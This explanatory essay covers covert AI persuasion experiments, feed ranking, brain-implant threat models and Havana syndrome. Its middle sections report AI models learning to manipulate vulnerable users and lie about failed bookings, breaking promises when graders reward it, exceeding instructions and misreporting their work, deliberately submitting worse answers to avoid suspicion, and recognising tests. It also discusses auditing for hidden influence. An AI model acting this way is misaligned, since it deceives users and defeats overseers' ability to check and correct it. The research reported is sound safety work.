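In all these experiments, researchers paid people to talk about a chosen subject. An everyday assistant with a hidden agenda would first have to bring the subject up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how well this works. They built a chatbot with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in three American states. After the participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers divided 3,160 of them into groups.

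For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was told to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

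That one conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden campaign. If the participants had voted on a payment of $1,500 a month, the conversation would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points. The eight-week hidden campaign would have shifted it by about 1 point, which is small enough to be chance. The hidden campaign did have a small effect on a more sensitive measure that combined three questions.

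Part of the problem was a lack of opportunity. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it come up, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even the people it did argue with changed their views only slightly. Its remarks about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, so these people read much less argument.

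Some people also seem to have sensed that something was wrong. Those with the secretly instructed chatbot were slightly more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they did not use it noticeably less during the experiment, and they trusted it about as much as the others trusted theirs.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that an assistant can easily change its user's politics in secret. But it covers only one issue, and Velez and colleagues deliberately gave their chatbot restrained instructions. A company could push harder or train its model to be more persuasive, though this would be easier to detect. The participants also knew they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material.

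The earlier example of 50 million voters assumed that a slanted assistant would change one vote in 200. The experiment cannot confirm or rule out an effect of that size, because the true effect on the vote could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one.

In a second, less reassuring test on the same platform, researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it more positively to some of them. This shifted opinions about half as much as the open argument over basic income had, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore work when people are already discussing the subject.

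People rarely ask chatbots about politics. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. But someone who wants a new car may well ask an assistant which one to buy. Such advice gives sponsors an opportunity that political campaigns seldom get, and it is closer to what Rosenberg fears.

### What a feed chooses to show

Social media can influence people through the order in which it shows them posts. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested this on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 American election campaign and published the results in Science in 2025. They did this without the company's help, by having about 1,250 volunteers install a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic principles. For ten days, the extension moved these posts up in some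 volunteers' feeds and down in others'.

People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of them felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare this to the change that usually occurs over about three years in the United States. The change in feeling is small, but the volunteers only had to read their feeds as usual, so this kind of influence does not depend on getting people to talk about politics.

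In an experiment during the 2020 election, some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of the order the platforms' algorithms chose. They spent less time on the platforms, but researchers found no clear change in their political attitudes. The content a feed promotes probably matters more than whether an algorithm orders it.

### From a shifted average to a controlled person

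An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move. Either way, the message's sender could not be sure what any one person would think afterwards.

This uncertainty can be put in numbers. Suppose that opinions in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and that persuasion has moved one group's average by d standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions vary. The chance that a random person from the persuaded group is more favourable than a random person from the other group is:

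Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. With no persuasion, the chance is 50%. The open conversation about basic income had a d of 0.36, which raises the chance to 60%. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had a d of 0.034, which gives 51%. To reach 99%, which would begin to look like control, d would have to be about 3.3, roughly nine times the effect of the open conversation.

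The same averages could also hide large changes in a few people. Cases in which chatbots reinforced delusions suggest that someone who is becoming mentally ill may respond to an agreeable chatbot very differently from a typical volunteer. An experiment with thousands of mostly healthy participants might include too few such people for their reactions to show in the results.

Most persuasive effects also fade, though not completely. In the 2025 British experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. About a third of the American election effect lasted that long, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people's moral judgments shifted after short chats, largely without their awareness, and moved even further over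 the next two weeks. Since persuasion usually weakens with time, other researchers should repeat that experiment before anyone relies on it.

Much less is known about people who talk to the same AI every day. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with the companion app Replika for three weeks with people who played word games. It noted that earlier trials had lasted three to five weeks. *Talk2AI* (2026) records four rounds of persuasive conversation with each of 770 Italian adults.

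In another trial, people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Among those told to discuss personal topics, 43% of conversations involved emotional support. The trial, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), found that such support can shift people's preferences even when they did not choose to seek it from an AI. This would matter if a company later used people's attachment to a chatbot to sell or promote something, because they may listen more to a companion they rely on than to a stranger in a survey. Even the eight-week experiment on basic income was short compared with the years some people have spent talking to chatbots.

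## Whether an AI would seek such influence, and whether it could stay hidden

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which way to sway people. Outside the laboratory, an AI could try to sway people because someone instructs it to, because its training happens to reward influence nobody asked for, or because it has aims of its own. The evidence is strongest for instructions and weakest for independent aims.

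### When someone gives the order

Models already follow instructions to influence people secretly, as the eight-week experiment on basic income showed. They may also go further than their instructions allow. Akbulut and colleagues gave one version of Gemini 3 Pro a secret goal without telling it to manipulate anyone, and instructed it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation. It still used manipulative tactics in 9% of its replies. This version and the one told to manipulate most often used appeals to fear, attacks on other groups and appeals to guilt.

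That figure is the closest the experiment came to measuring a natural tendency to manipulate. But the researchers chose which side the model argued for, so the figure shows how a model pursues an assigned goal and provides little evidence about which goals it would choose for itself.

### How training can reward manipulation

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to imitate good answers. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If part of the score comes from users clicking "thumbs up", training favours answers that get clicks. Correct answers often get them, but so can flattery or a lie the user never discovers. Training can therefore favour flattery and lies without anyone intending it and without the model having a plan.

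In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this by training a small model on approval from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

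The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users easy to manipulate. The model learned to recognise them from their background details and gave them harmful encouragement, while it treated almost everyone else properly. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety training barely reduced the bad behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another AI to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes left a model that manipulated people more subtly.

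These users were language models instructed to reward bad advice, and their background details hinted heavily at who was gullible. Real people are harder to read, but a real assistant may have months of conversations to help it work out who is vulnerable.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, in a ChatGPT update that OpenAI had to withdraw. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattering users, the new version fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

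The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It began a full rollback three days after completing the release. Asking users whether they liked the model was a poor way to detect excessive flattery, because flattery can make users like a model more.

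People may also like flattery that does them no good. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a flattering AI, participants were more certain they were right in a dispute and less willing to apologise to the other person. Yet they trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again.

### What the latest measurements add

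User approval now seems to explain only part of why models flatter users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly published models after each stage of training. By the end of the imitation stage, the models' flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, agreement with users' opinions then rose from 82% to 94% during a stage that rewards answers a computer can check and doesn't depend on users' approval.

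*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that counting how often a model changes its answer mixes up how strongly the user's claim pushes the model with how firmly the model initially held its answer. One of the three tests Yang and colleagues used has this problem. The other two do not, and they also show that most of the flattery was present before preference training.

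*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined the choices people make when they compare two AI answers. In three datasets of such choices, people preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of this was harmless because the user was right. A clearer problem was that placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A wearable assistant would have a far more detailed description of its user.

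Flattery is an unusual kind of control, though, because it mostly pushes people further towards what they already think rather than towards a view the AI or its maker has chosen. The exception is the decision to keep talking to the AI, which a company may well want to influence.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of AI characters that Meta trained to be more engaging on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. To help select training examples, the team used a program that predicted whether a user would reply within ten minutes. In week-long trials, the best version raised the depth of users' engagement by 19.4%.

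The characters may just have become more fun to talk to. But *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. This is only a correlation, and it does not show that Meta's training produced such messages. It does suggest that a system might learn to express romantic interest if its score depended on keeping people talking and nobody checked how it did so.

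### Does any AI have aims of its own?

A model that shares its developers' aims and a model that pursues only a high score will behave identically as long as the scoring system rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. Researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run, before any safety training.

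They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
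|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it expected to score well. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report to regulators. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, but found that none explained the change well.

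This is good evidence that training can produce a model that puts its score above its developers' wishes. It is much weaker evidence for the arguments that a superintelligent AI would seek power over people. A model that pursues a high score would have a reason to influence whoever awards it, and that could be a person. But the tests used unreleased versions of o3 and were about computer code and honesty.

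In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of a more recent model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

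An AI that secretly influenced people would need to overstep its instructions and misreport its work. But a model can also do both just to finish a task, without any larger goal. OpenAI's testing also worked, since it found this behavior in a model before the public could use it.

None of these tests shows an AI seeking influence over human bodies. The closest cases are the simulated therapy conversations, where the model encouraged drug use because doing so earned approval, and Google DeepMind's supplement experiments, where the researchers chose which product to promote. None of the tests put a model in charge of an insulin pump or a brain stimulator, so they cannot show what it would do with one.

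### The traces that influence leaves

Whoever chose the direction, an attempt to influence people leaves evidence, which differs from one route to another.

| Route | Evidence | Who could see it | How it might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the settings of a pump or implant | Device logs; symptoms | Patient, clinic, manufacturer | Someone who replaced the device's software might falsify its logs |
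| Sending commands over the internet | Network traffic; records on the maker's servers | Manufacturer, internet provider, security specialist | Encryption hides the content, and a harmful command may resemble a normal one |
| Slanting a conversation | The text of the chat | User, AI company | Each remark may seem reasonable by itself |
| Slanting a feed or an assistant for many users | Statistical differences between groups of users | AI company, or an auditor with its data | Nobody makes the comparison |

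Physical influence is usually the easiest to prove. A single unexplained dose in an insulin pump's log is strong evidence, and the patient's blood sugar can confirm it. Changes in mood are harder to trace, because people have bad weeks for many reasons. Detecting either kind of influence requires someone to check the device's log.

A chatbot's user can see the whole conversation and may still not know why the chatbot behaves as it does. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed ChatGPT's flattery, some of whom then used it only for practical tasks. Many believed that OpenAI had made it flattering on purpose to keep them engaged, but they had no way to check.

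An AI with aims of its own would also have to hide them from its developers, and there are early signs of the skills needed to do so. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Other models recognised that an exercise was a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

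Developers often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and they discovered some of these cases that way, but this does not catch everything. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

Hiding a months-long campaign is still much harder than hiding something in one test. An AI that slanted millions of conversations would leave a written record of every one, on servers that it might not control, and any user could save a copy. Influencing only a few people would leave fewer records but also give it less power.

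### How many people it takes to detect a nudge

Suppose that an assistant secretly shifts its users' opinion on some issue by 2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Opinions on the issue vary widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points. An auditor wants to compare users of this assistant with users of a neutral version, after assigning people to the two versions at random. The number needed in each group is:

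n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the shift. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no shift. The value 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ. With σ = 30 and δ = 2, n is about 3,500 people per group, or 7,000 in all. Detecting a shift half as large would require four times as many people.

A single user could not notice such a nudge. Someone whose opinion has moved from 50 to 52 cannot know what they would have thought after using the neutral version, and opinions drift by that much anyway. Even if we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the slanted assistant would be more favourable only about 52% of the time.

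The auditor's task gets harder if the assistant singles out vulnerable people, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did. If it shifts 2% of its users by 20 points and leaves the rest alone, the average moves by only 0.4 points, and the auditor would need about 88,000 people per group to detect the shift. An auditor who could identify the vulnerable users would need only about 36 of them per group, and could expect to find that many among 1,800 ordinary users.

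The auditor also may not know which issue to check. Testing 100 unrelated issues at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms even if the assistant were neutral. A stricter threshold solves this, but detecting a 2-point shift then requires more people, about 8,400 per group.

### Who needs to hold the data

A large AI company has enough users for any of these comparisons and can randomly assign them to different versions. To detect influence, it would also have to measure what people came to believe, buy or do. In 2025 OpenAI compared groups of users before it released the flattering update, but it looked at measures such as approval and usage.

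A company that slanted its assistant on purpose would have no reason to publish such a comparison. An independent investigator would therefore need to see which version each user had, what the assistant told them and what happened afterwards. If the AI is under suspicion, these records must also be stored where it cannot alter them. For an implant, the clinic should keep its own copy of the device's log, and one patient's log may be enough.

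Outsiders can do some of this without the company's help. They can set up test accounts with different profiles, ask the same questions from each and compare the answers, much as Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta did with their 14 models. This is cheap and needs no private data, but it fails if the AI recognises the test accounts or manipulates only people with a long history of real conversations. Volunteers could share their own chats, but those chats would not show what a neutral version would have told them.

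Giving auditors all of the company's records would create a new danger, because a manipulator could use a file of people's conversations, moods and weaknesses. An auditor could instead run the comparison on the company's servers and take away only the results for each group, but would then have to trust that the records were complete.

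## How plausible scenarios are told apart from speculation

With good records, assessors can tell whether a device or an assistant has already influenced someone. For harms nobody has seen yet, they have to break the scenario into steps and look for evidence for each one. Most of their tools come from computer security and engineering, and none of them covers everything.

### Turning a worry into steps

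To judge whether a stranger could use a brain stimulator to make its owner miserable, an assessor would begin with a threat model, a written account of who could cause the harm, by what route, against what defences and with what result. "Hackers could control people through implants" is too vague to test. "Someone within radio range could change a stimulator's settings and lower the patient's mood" includes a route and a result that researchers can check. But even a clear and detailed threat model can describe an impossible attack.

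The assessor can then draw an attack tree, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives, such as going through the patient's phone or the clinic's equipment. Others are steps that must all succeed, such as gaining access to the stimulator and learning which setting affects mood. Estimating what each branch would cost the attacker helps defenders decide what to fix. If an attack through the phone would cost £200,000 and one by radio would cost £5,000, better phone security will do little for the patient until someone fixes the radio link.

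A tree contains only the routes that its authors thought of, and a cleverer attacker might find others.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an international standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. The score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much damage an attacker could do to a system or its data. Some flaws let anyone change a device's settings or switch it off, without a password or a mistake by the user. Under version 3.1, such a flaw scores 9.1 if an attacker can exploit it over the internet, 8.1 if the attacker must be nearby, and 6.1 if the attacker must touch the device. A printer would get the same scores as a pacemaker with the same flaw. Version 4.0, released in 2023, lets assessors record danger to human life, but the base score still leaves it out. The score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is, so a flaw can score 9.1 even if no criminal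 ever uses it.

In guidance from 2016, the FDA told medical-device manufacturers to weigh how easily someone could exploit a flaw against how badly it could hurt a patient. Manufacturers use ease of exploitation instead of probability because too few attacks are known to calculate one. This method works well for insulin pumps, since doctors know what an overdose does, but less well for a slight change in mood or judgment, which is hard to rate on a scale of injury severity.

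Technology readiness levels, which NASA began developing in the 1970s, describe how close an invention is to practical use. They run from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principle, to 9, when the finished system has worked in real operation. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease is at level 9. The ultrasound helmet that altered activity in seven volunteers' brains is probably at about level 4, which means its parts work together in a laboratory. A level applies only to a particular purpose, so a stimulator can be at level 9 for treating a tremor and at level 1 or below for changing someone's politics. The levels don't show how long the next step will take, and some inventions never leave the laboratory.

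When there are no past cases to count, assessors can ask experts for probabilities. In a well-run exercise, the experts first answer alone, then read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The organisers may give more weight to people who did well on test questions with known answers. This process is better than one person's guess, such as Caplan's 5% for a lasting world dictatorship, but it cannot create knowledge that nobody has. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median forecaster with an outstanding record gave about 0.4%, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

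None of these tools was made to measure what AI adds. CSIS recommends comparing what a particular attacker already has with what the attack requires, then working out which missing resources AI can supply. The answer will differ between a novice and a government using the same model. In one biology study, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for producing a virus as people with only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed the whole process. A model could likewise give someone an excellent plan for attacking a pacemaker they cannot reach.

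### The Yale threat model

Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, built a threat model around a typical patient with a modern wireless implant. The team, based mainly at Yale, sorted the threats using the four kinds of access in CVSS:

- physical access, which means touching the device itself;
- local access, such as through a phone paired with the implant;
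- local adjacent access, from another machine on the same local network;
- network access, from anywhere else in the world.

They spent little time on physical access, because the device is inside the patient's head.

Schroder and colleagues list seven consequences in a table. Two of them, stolen or lost data and "physiological takeover" (in which a device acts on someone else's command), are also risks with other medical devices. A third, a disabled device, is partly new because resetting a brain-computer interface (BCI) may require surgery. Schroder's team considers the other four unique to BCIs: unwanted movement, unwanted brain stimulation, false or missing images in artificial vision, and speech with words added or left out.

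Some of these labels are doubtful. A hacked muscle stimulator could also cause unwanted movement. A second table lists malicious software updates as unique to BCIs, although pacemakers can be updated too, and the paper itself cites a 2018 news article about malware on a pacemaker. The distinction matters because BCI makers can copy existing defences if other devices share the problem, but may have to invent their own if it is new.

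The table also has a column for whether AI increases each risk, and all seven entries are "yes." That may be true, but it does not help a manufacturer decide what to fix first. Neither table includes probabilities. Schroder and colleagues later call adversarial inputs (signals designed to fool the AI that interprets brain activity) the primary current risk to BCIs. But the table of risks by type of access has no row for them, possibly because such an attack can work through what the patient sees or hears, which does not fit neatly into any of the four kinds of access.

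The model mainly covers average patients and opportunistic attackers with little skill. This is a reasonable place to start, since most patients have no powerful enemies. Schroder and colleagues say that prominent people will face more targeted attacks, and that government-backed groups may develop threats the model does not cover. AI weakens the assumption that attackers have little skill, because a capable AI system may let an unskilled attacker find flaws that once took an expert to find.

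Elsewhere in the paper, Schroder and colleagues warn that a breach of a standardised BCI could affect millions of people at once, which they call "one of the most severe cybersecurity threats imaginable". They say it could disable key workers, disorient the public or let an enemy collect thoughts and memories from a whole population.

This warning does not follow from the paper's threat model. The model covers a low-skill attacker and one typical patient, but the warning requires an attacker who can reach millions of users. Those users do not exist yet, and no implant can read out memories in the way the warning describes. The paper also repeats a suggestion that an attacker who moved from one implant to another in the same patient might gain total control of that person. An attacker who controlled both a pacemaker and a brain stimulator could hurt the patient through either device, but still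 could not choose the patient's thoughts.

Part of the warning is sound. A single flaw in a very common implant could expose everyone who had it, and preventing this is cheaper before millions of people have had surgery. A 2020 comparison reproduced in the paper found that none of seven earlier devices, including one from Neuralink, encrypted its data. Schroder and colleagues want implants to let patients switch off the wireless connection, check that updates are genuine, and restore the old software if an update fails. These measures would also help protect individual patients, so the case for them does not depend on a society-wide attack being plausible.

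### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a scenario needs six steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and success at one makes no difference to the others. The chance that all six succeed is:

0.5⁶ = 0.0156, or about 1.6%

When a story is vivid, people tend to forget that two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The group asked about both events gave higher estimates.

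Multiplication can also mislead, especially when the steps share a cause. Suppose that half of all attackers are experts who succeed at each step 90% of the time, and the other half are amateurs who succeed 10% of the time. The average chance at each step is still 50%. But an attacker who completes the first step is probably an expert, so the chance of completing the second rises to 82%. The chance of completing all six is:

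0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.266, or about 27%

This is 17 times the original answer. A very capable AI could be a shared cause of this kind, because the same ability might help it find a flaw, write the attack and hide the evidence.

One step in a scenario can also make another less likely. A stronger current is more likely to change someone's behaviour, but the person is also more likely to feel it. If a stimulator could change behaviour only at settings the patient noticed, it might have a 50% chance of changing behaviour and a 50% chance of going unnoticed, but no chance of doing both.

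When an attacker has alternative routes to the same harm, the odds for one route understate the odds of the harm. If there are ten independent routes, each with a 1.6% chance, the chance that at least one works is about 15%. If every step can be completed in two independent ways, each with a 50% chance, the chance per step rises to 75% and the chance for the whole chain rises to 18%.

Sceptics can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. The accident with the faulty insulin pump app took six. The company had to release a new version, the version had to contain a serious error, the company's tests had to miss it, patients had to install it, the error had to drain the pump's battery, and some patients had to come to harm before they could fix the problem. At 50% each, these steps also give 1.6%, yet all of them happened in 2024. Splitting them further would have lowered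 the calculated probability without making the accident any less likely. The steps also depended on one another, since an app with an obvious error would probably never have reached patients.

Believers can make the opposite mistake by leaving steps out. The claim "An attacker takes over the implant, and then controls the person" lists two steps, but the second requires several others, including making the implant produce a chosen thought. If any necessary step is physically impossible, the whole scenario has a probability of zero.

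Disagreements about the probability of each step grow when those probabilities are multiplied. If a scenario requires six independent steps, a 30% chance for each makes the whole scenario about 0.07% likely, while a 70% chance for each makes it nearly 12% likely, about 160 times higher. A single figure for a chain of guesses is therefore of little use. The chain is more useful for finding the step with the weakest evidence, which researchers can then test.

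### Havana syndrome

American officials have spent years investigating a claim that a hidden device harmed people from a distance. In late 2016, US diplomats and intelligence officers in Cuba began to report sudden sounds or pressure in the head, followed by dizziness, headaches and trouble concentrating. More than 1,400 people connected to the US government have since reported similar incidents around the world, according to *What the House report says about Havana Syndrome* (Silverman, 2026). Investigators looked for a culprit, a consistent injury and a mechanism that could explain the symptoms.

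The main proposed mechanism was pulsed radio waves. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Illness in U.S. Government Employees and Their Families* (2020) found that many of the sudden early symptoms were consistent with them. Alan Frey had shown in the early 1960s that people can hear radio pulses as buzzing, clicking or knocking, and can feel pressure in the head. In one of his set-ups, each pulse lasted six millionths of a second and there were 244 a second, so the transmitter was on for 0.15% of the time. The average power was low, but each pulse was several hundred times stronger than the average. The expert committee behind the 2020 report had no measurements of the diplomats' exposure, and it noted that experiments to find a harmful dose in people would be hard to justify ethically.

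Another group of experts set out a stricter test in a summary that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, or ODNI, declassified in February 2022. They called a mechanism plausible only if every member agreed that there was some credible evidence for each of five links:

1. Someone could build and hide a source that produced the necessary energy.
2. The energy could travel to the person.
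3. It could enter the body.
4. It could then cause a biological effect.
5. That effect could explain the reported symptoms.

Pulsed electromagnetic energy, especially radio waves, passed this test, although the panel noted a lack of systematic research on people. The necessary signals could travel tens to hundreds of metres through air. Ultrasound passed only when the source was close to the victim, because ultrasound travels poorly through air and walls. Audible sound, ionising radiation and ordinary heating by radio waves failed as explanations on their own. The panel judged that stress and suggestion could explain some incidents, but not the most distinctive ones.

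The panel tested whether each link was possible. It did not assess how likely the whole chain was or who might be responsible. Its findings were compatible with the intelligence agencies' 2023 conclusion that a foreign adversary was "very unlikely" to have caused the incidents, because a weapon can be feasible even if nobody used it.

The search for an injury produced conflicting results. The 2022 panel had seen samples from a few people that showed brief rises in chemical markers suggesting nerve cell damage. In a study published in 2024, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) compared affected people with healthy volunteers and found no significant evidence of brain injury on MRI scans and no difference in most clinical measures, but stressed that the symptoms were real and could be disabling. *"Ray guns," Salem witch trials and a mocking happy hour* (Scribner, 2026) reports that some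 people had their NIH examinations more than 1,400 days after they fell ill. A scan almost four years later could easily miss an injury that had healed.

In the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (January 2025), five of the seven agencies or offices involved still thought it very unlikely that a foreign actor was responsible. One now saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a new weapon or prototype on a small number of people. Another saw the same chance that such a device existed, but thought its use in these incidents unlikely. Both had low confidence in their judgments.

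The agencies' wording sounds more definite than their judgments are. By their standard, "very unlikely" means a 5% to 20% chance, and a "roughly even chance" with low confidence is close to not knowing. The assessment also listed ways it could be wrong, such as a covert operation that escaped detection or important symptoms hidden among more common ones.

In June 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, withdrew both assessments. Her office said they had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed other views and relied on an ethically flawed medical study, according to Lillis in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*. The office also accused the agencies of limiting the intelligence they collected and then treating the absence of evidence as support for their conclusion.

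Finding no evidence of an attack is a stronger reason to doubt one when the search was thorough. As an invented example, suppose someone starts out thinking that an attack is as likely as not. If a thorough search would find evidence of a real attack 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance of an attack to 17%. If a poor search would find evidence only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers it only to 44%. A poor search therefore leaves us roughly where we started, and is not evidence that an attack took place.

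Officials have since given more attention to the weapon theory. In July 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) renamed its team for these incidents the "Directed Energy Bio-Effects" team and announced nearly $3 million in compensation. Lillis reports that the government had also paid more than $10 million for a device that produces pulsed radio waves and contains Russian parts. None of this connects a device to an incident, and the compensation recognises that people are ill, whatever the cause.

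On 8 December 2026, the House Intelligence Committee released an 84-page report by its Republican investigators, who had held 74 interviews. They alleged that CIA officials and some NIH researchers played down brain injuries, interfered with medical research and tried to hide what they had done. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed some of the findings but acknowledged the mistreatment of officers. The NIH's director announced an investigation into the agency's studies. The report did not determine what caused the incidents or whether a foreign government was involved, so the cause was still in dispute.

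Proof of an attack would be evidence that a device can hurt or disorient people at a distance, but none of the inquiries found that anyone had used one to choose what the victims thought.

### Four grades of evidence

Probabilities for scenarios like these are mostly guesses, so it is often clearer to grade the evidence:

- Observed in the world: it has happened to people outside a test, and there is good evidence of the cause.
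- Demonstrated in tests: researchers have produced the effect in volunteers or on real equipment.
- Possible but missing named steps: known science does not rule it out, but nobody has shown at least one necessary step, and the assessor can say which.
- Contradicted by known physics or biology: it would require something that well-tested science says cannot happen.

The grades measure the strength of the evidence, not the danger, so an attack that nobody has carried out could be far worse than a rare accident that has already happened. A scenario belongs in the third grade only if its missing step is named. This rules out frightening ideas that rest on "someone might find a way," because nobody can test that.

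| Scenario | Grade | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update changes insulin doses | Observed in the world | The 2024 phone app fault shut down pumps and injured patients |
| Someone uses AI to attack one implant | Possible but missing a named step | Researchers have taken over implants, and AI has found serious flaws in other software, but no public test has combined the two |
| Someone attacks every unit of one implant model | Possible but missing named steps | Nobody has shown a remote route that reaches every unit and can change its treatment |
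| Chatbots shift average opinion | Demonstrated in tests | Experiments with tens of thousands of people found shifts of several percentage points |
| Images trigger seizures | Observed in the world | A cartoon did this to Japanese viewers in 1997, and an attacker did it to a journalist in 2016 |
| Phone signals insert beliefs into people without implants | Contradicted by known physics and biology | The signal reverses direction too fast to make neurons fire, and firing them would not supply a belief |

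Small changes in a scenario's wording can change its grade. The insulin app stopped pumps rather than making them calculate the wrong dose, so it is an example of an unintended change in treatment, not of someone choosing a dose. An attack on a single implant, carried out without AI, is at the second grade because researchers have done it on real devices. Chatbots have shifted people's views on average in experiments, but nobody has shown that one can reliably change a chosen person's vote. A phone can change brain activity in someone whose stimulator accepts commands from it, so the last row covers only people without implants.

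Frey's experiments do not make the phone-signal scenario plausible, because an ordinary phone is far too weak to produce such sounds, and making someone hear a buzz does not implant a belief.

Havana syndrome involves two claims that need separate grades. Researchers have demonstrated the first, that radio pulses can produce strange sounds and sensations. The second, that a foreign government used such pulses against American officials, is possible but missing named steps, because nobody has publicly linked a device to a particular incident or measured the pulses that reached a victim. The 2022 panel recommended testing people for signs of injury within hours of an incident and developing better detectors, which could supply some of the missing evidence if another occurs.

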